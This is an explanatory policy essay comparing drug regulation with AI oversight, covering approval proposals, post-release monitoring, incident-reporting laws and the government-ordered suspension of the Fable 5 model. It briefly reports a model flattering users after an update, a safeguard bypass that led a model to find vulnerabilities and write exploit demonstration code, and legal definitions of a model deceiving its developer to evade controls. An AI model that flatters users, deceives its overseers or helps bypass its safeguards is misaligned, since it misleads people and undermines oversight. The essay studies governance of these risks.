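The companies have made all the release decisions so far themselves. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested a different arrangement when he compared safety checks for new AI models with the FDA's approval of drugs. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, on AI innovation and security, does not adopt that arrangement and rules out a licensing requirement.

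In September the administration and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The news site Axios summarized part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

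Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, and the centrist think tank Third Way favour mandatory approval. The American Enterprise Institute and the Cato Institute, which generally prefer lighter regulation, oppose it.

The history of drugs offers a strong argument for requiring regulatory approval. Merck and GlaxoSmithKline held data about heart attacks that outsiders needed, and each had a financial interest in interpreting the evidence favourably. AI companies are in a similar position. A serious failure would also harm many people who never chose to use a model.

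The most obvious objection is that phases like those in drug trials would be too slow for AI. Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Even the 180 days that the 1962 law allowed for the government's review would be long for AI, since OpenAI planned to replace its best model after about a month. Delay also keeps people from benefiting from a better model, and established companies can bear the expense of waiting more easily than new ones.

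An AI regulator would also find it harder to define what it was approving. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Amodei's solution is to test only for the gravest dangers. He compares AI to "cars, airplanes, or drugs", but takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful systems for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release if it judged one of these risks unacceptable.

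A company would not have to prove that its model was useful, so the plan is closer to the American drug law of 1938, which dealt with safety alone, than to the law of 1962. Much would depend on the rule for unclear evidence. If a model could go on sale unless the government objected, overworked reviewers would face deadlines like those Kelsey faced with thalidomide. If it had to wait for permission, the company would have to supply better evidence, but an official could also delay the model indefinitely or for political reasons. Amodei asks for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

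Lifland doubts that any procedure can remove contested judgments while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. He still wants the government to have the power, because he trusts companies less to weigh the risks and benefits. The FDA had a similar problem in 1962, when the law required well-controlled investigations before most companies knew how to run them, and the requirement helped to spread the method. But randomised trials had already worked by then, whereas AI regulators do not yet have, for example, a test for deception that a model could not recognise as a test.

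Companies could still be sued over AI systems that had been approved for release. Amodei argues that a company that obeys AI safety laws should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but adds that liability alone would not be enough. American courts treat drugs similarly, allowing patients to sue over an inadequate warning even though the FDA approved the label.

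### Medical AI already needs permission

Companies often need permission before they can sell AI for diagnosis or treatment. A program that looks for tumours on scans has a stated use, so a regulator can ask how well it performs. But this requirement has produced little evidence from trials. Of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared, only three had been tested for their effect on patient outcomes.

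Companies can bring most AI medical devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. A company may show that its program finds tumours accurately on stored images. This accuracy is again a surrogate, because doctors may ignore a correct warning, or finding a tumour earlier may make no difference to the patient. Researchers in Sweden gathered better evidence by randomly assigning more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support and counting the cancers that appeared between screenings. These cancers were no more common with AI support.

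Medical regulators have also had to deal with products that change. Since 2022, American law has let a company include in its application a plan that lists future modifications and the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. This suits improvements that developers can foresee, such as retraining on images from a new scanner. Writing a plan would be much harder for a general-purpose model whose next version may have abilities nobody expected.

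A proposal in Britain would authorise medical AI in stages, with limited use first and wider use as evidence accumulates. Hospitals are a good place to try this because they know which patients a program has assessed, can compare wards or clinics that use it with others that do not, and can return to the previous method if it performs badly.

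## Monitoring and recalling AI models after release

A hospital that tries out a diagnostic program can compare the program's answers with what doctors later find. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for doing this. They want monitoring to work like a statistical test. The hospital records how accurate a program is at the start, decides how large a fall it will tolerate, and tests whether accuracy has since fallen by more than that.

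Suppose a program found 90% of tumours at first and the hospital will accept no less than 87%. If it later finds 168 of 200 tumours, or 84%, chance could still explain the shortfall, but chance is a poor explanation if it finds 840 of 1,000. Calculating these rates requires knowing which patients really had tumours, and those results often come late or not at all.

Dolin and colleagues leave out language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. These models have no single task on which to measure accuracy, but their developers can see in great detail how people use them.

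### What a developer can see

A drug company seldom learns what happens after a patient takes a drug, but a developer that hosts an AI model on its own servers receives every request and sends every answer. It knows which version produced each answer, and when. Filters can block dangerous requests as they arrive, and staff can later search stored conversations for patterns of misuse.

These searches depend on how long the company keeps its records. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* admits that this policy hurts its relations with customers. Thirty days may be enough to catch someone attacking a filter, but records deleted after that cannot help explain a harm that appears a year later.

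OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that some content got through ChatGPT's filters because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. The company was also still working out how ChatGPT should respond when someone expresses suicidal intent in one conversation and then starts another.

Much of the harm does not appear in the developer's records. If a fraudster uses a model to write a letter, the developer may have the text but cannot see who loses money. The victim never used the model and may not know that AI was involved. When people run open weights on their own computers, the developer receives no records and does not know how many users there are.

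### 1.2 million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* points out that this was about 1.2 million people a week, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. A trial of 1,000 users would probably have included one or two such users in a given week, with a 22% chance of including none.

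OpenAI knows how many people use ChatGPT, a denominator that spontaneous drug reports lack, but without a comparison group its estimate cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, helped anyone, or had no effect. In American surveys, more than 1% of adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year. That yearly figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly one, but it shows that there would be many such people without ChatGPT. Some may also turn to ChatGPT because they are already in distress.

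The 0.15% is uncertain, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. When a condition is rare, even a good detector produces many false alarms. Suppose the true rate is 0.05%, and a detector finds 90% of the real cases but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It would flag about 0.145% of all users, nearly three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms. Experts also disagree about how to rate the model's answers to sensitive conversations, with clinicians agreeing with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

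OpenAI also estimated that an update had led to a 65% drop in the rate of answers that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm. This rate is a surrogate endpoint, because it measures what the model wrote, not what happened to the people who read it.

A randomised comparison would provide better evidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the weekly rate from 0.15% to 0.12%, OpenAI would need about 235,000 users in each group. The trial would be larger than almost any drug trial but would include only 0.06% of ChatGPT's users. It would compare two versions of ChatGPT, so it could not show what would have happened without either. It would also count only what people typed, so if one version made users less willing to confide in it, the rate would fall and the change would look like an improvement.

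### What companies must report

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents. The table gives the main rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rules | Status | Deadline for a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office |
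| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or in urgent cases an authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or in urgent cases an authority such as the police |

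The European duty applies to general-purpose models that could pose what the Act calls systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet it. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

The code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It has ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model was responsible, a rule that ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains for infrastructure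 disruptions. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025)).

The American laws are much narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which it defines as any of the following:

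- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York uses the same definitions, but the 72 hours begin as soon as the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred (New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026)).

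California's law would probably not require a report if one person died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, and it would not have covered the GPT-4o update that flattered users. A drug company, by contrast, must tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected reaction even in a single patient. FAERS, the FDA's database of such reports, can reveal a pattern among cases that each look like bad luck on their own. California's system is more like the investigation of plane crashes, since it starts only after something has gone badly and visibly wrong.

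The public will also see much less. Anyone can search the FDA's reports, apart from private details. California and New York exempt the reports they receive from public-records laws. New York will publish only an annual summary without company names, starting in 2028. Secrecy may make companies more candid and keep attackers from learning about weaknesses, but it prevents outside researchers from finding patterns that officials miss.

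Nobody yet knows how well companies will comply. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal in November 2026 and that a similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027. According to the same article, companies in New York face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for the largest developers. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

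In Europe, the difficulty so far has been deciding which incidents companies must report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests that OpenAI filed a report the law did not require. But a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, RubyGems, and the EU AI Act is unclear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that companies had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face but might not have to report future incidents. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was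 questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Several proposals would bring AI reporting closer to drug surveillance. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states exchange their confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the UK government to set up its own incident-reporting system. The public AI Incident Database already collects cases, but it relies heavily on news reports and so misses harms that no journalist covers.

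A closer equivalent of FAERS would accept reports of suspected harm from users, doctors and victims, and record which model and version was involved. Many cases would go unreported, as they do with drugs. But developers know how many people use each version of a hosted model. If they had to supply those numbers, officials could calculate a reporting rate for each version, which they usually cannot do for a drug using FAERS alone.

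### The suspension of Fable 5

Recalling a model can be much faster than investigating it. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around some of the model's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of their report.

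On 12 June, the Commerce Department notified Anthropic by letter that the company needed an export licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

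Access returned in steps. On 26 June the department allowed organisations named in an annex to a second letter to use Mythos 5 again (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Bove puts their number at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5. By Anthropic's figures, the filter succeeds over 99% of the time in blocking the technique Amazon had reported, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

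### Was there enough evidence?

The government and Anthropic disagreed about what Amazon's researchers had found. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the case that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made publicly for the government. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the safeguards could fail, and that officials had asked Anthropic to repair the model or withdraw it. By his account, the company refused, so the government used export controls as a last resort. He also said that the safeguard bypass made a cyber weapon operable.

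Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence, and that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing new models. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that demonstrated an attack.

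If those tests are right, switching off Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. Regulators restricted rosiglitazone more readily because patients could take pioglitazone instead. With AI models, alternatives also make a restriction less effective, because attackers can switch to them as easily as customers can. A bypass should therefore be judged by how much it adds to what people can already do, which Anthropic proposes to use as one of its measures of severity.

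But Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, while the government published no assessment that outsiders could compare with them. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for assessing models (S&P Global (2026)). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the government needed to explain why the old safeguards had justified a worldwide shutdown.

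The Cato Institute objected mainly to the procedure. The day after the order, it argued that the order failed three tests of the rule of law: the public learned of it from Anthropic instead of the government, companies could not have known the rule in advance, and it was doubtful that export law covered the use of a model at all. Cato also asked why the government had not restricted other companies' models with similar abilities.

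In July, Londoño took Cato's argument further in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), calling the result of the government's approach "a licensing system in disguise". He opposes FDA-style approval for AI but considers the government's approach worse in some ways, because the FDA at least follows an established process, ties its decisions to specific risks and answers to Congress. Companies still did not know what had made Fable 5 too dangerous to sell or, later, safe enough to return.

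The legal doubts are substantial. Mayer Brown notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein nevertheless finds the department's authority plausible. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

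Anthropic and some of its critics agree that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. Anthropic wants the law to set a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also supports a power to block models in extraordinary cases, but thinks the order blocking Anthropic's latest model did not meet the necessary standard (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic's Latest AI Model*).

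Acting on incomplete evidence was not in itself unreasonable. Regulators have withdrawn most dangerous drugs based on case reports, and a bypass can spread online within hours. But the government could have acted just as fast and still given written reasons. Kessler said that letters like the one to Anthropic, unlike export licences, do not require other departments' formal approval. A law for AI could allow an immediate suspension, as the imminent-hazard rule does for drugs, and require an independent test soon afterwards. In Anthropic's case, testers could have checked within days whether other models produced the same results.

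### Hosted models and open weights

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in hours, whereas the FDA and Merrell needed months to recover thalidomide tablets from American doctors. Anthropic did not have to find customers or collect anything from them, because the weights had never left its servers. A drug company cannot alter a molecule that patients are already taking, but Anthropic added a filter and brought the same model back in less than three weeks. After its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI could instead return users to the previous version.

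Cutting off access to a model prevents only future use. It cannot delete a program someone has already written with the model's help, or make an attacker forget a flaw the model has found. It can also affect more people than intended. The government's order applied to foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart.

None of these measures work for models with open weights. A developer can take down the original file, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them delete it, 100 copies remain, and any of their owners can share the file again. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and a new filter protects only those who choose to install it.

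The EU's AI Office has had the power to order recalls since August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). If a model's weights are open, a recall order could stop the company from distributing more copies and might persuade responsible businesses to stop using the ones they have. It would do little to stop someone who wanted to use the model for a crime, just as withdrawing the slimming drug dinitrophenol did not end its sale.

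Open weights can also weaken the recall of a hosted model. Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for its open-weight models, was one of the systems that reproduced the Fable 5 findings in Anthropic's tests. An American order to Anthropic does not affect copies of a Chinese model. Developers who intend to publish a model's weights are safest if they host it first, fix the problems that monitoring reveals, and release the weights only when they have good reason to think a recall will not be necessary.

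### Businesses that depend on one model

Patients can suffer when a drug they need is withdrawn, as some did when natalizumab was suspended. Withdrawing an AI model can disrupt many organisations at once, including some that do not know they are using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that the models might be built into their sales platforms, programming tools or automated systems. Some of these switch to the newest model by default.

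Anthropic's other models stayed online, so many customers had an alternative. But a business may have to test a replacement before relying on it and check that its contracts and industry rules allow the change. Some of the most serious disruption affected security work. The recall was meant to prevent cyberattacks, but allied governments were already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems when they lost access, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

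Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the government acted. A year later, far more businesses would have built it into their work, and officials would have been under more pressure to leave a dangerous model running. This is the Collingridge dilemma again. Businesses can reduce the problem by keeping a tested substitute ready, preferably from another developer, because a second model from the same developer may share the fault or fall under the same order.

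### Could verified access serve as a register?

If Anthropic had known who its users were, it could have complied with the June order without cutting everyone off. Verified access means a developer checks who a customer is before letting them use a model or some of its abilities. The list of organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June was a simple form of this.

Such a list can do some of what the natalizumab register does. The developer knows who has access to the model, can exclude those most likely to misuse it, and can warn or disconnect users later. It can also ask users about problems that don't appear in the logs. If a hospital reported that the model's advice had led to a mistake, the developer could contact every other hospital on the list.

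The comparison fails in two ways. Natalizumab's register protects the patients on it, while a register of AI users mainly protects people who are not on it and whom nobody follows up. A nurse can also see which patient receives the drug, but an approved organisation may have thousands of employees, any of whom could misuse the model or lose a password. Greenberg Traurig points out that requests can also come through other companies' software and automated agents. Anthropic might verify the software company without knowing anything about the person using its software.

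Extending identity checks to the public would shut out many more people. Proving nationality usually takes a passport or similar document, which many people do not have. If a check wrongly rejected 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, eight million people would lose access. Paperwork has similarly kept some patients from getting clozapine.

A register would also attach names to conversations that may be more revealing than a medical record. These would include conversations with the more than a million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning. A thief who stole the identity documents and the logs could blackmail users, and a government could demand the records of its critics. Some people would stop confiding in the model, including some who have nobody else to tell.

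A separate company could check identities and tell the developer only whether a user qualifies. That would protect users' privacy better, but the developer would find it harder to trace a banned person who returned under another account, or to follow up with someone who had been harmed. Anonymity therefore makes a register less useful for the purposes that enrolment serves in medicine.

Verification is easier to justify when it applies only to the most dangerous abilities, because most people can then use a model for ordinary work without giving up their privacy. Anthropic's division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 works roughly this way. But small security firms, independent researchers and foreign organisations may struggle to get onto the approved list, even though they also defend systems that attackers target. They would need published criteria and a way to appeal, which the list of 26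 June did not offer.
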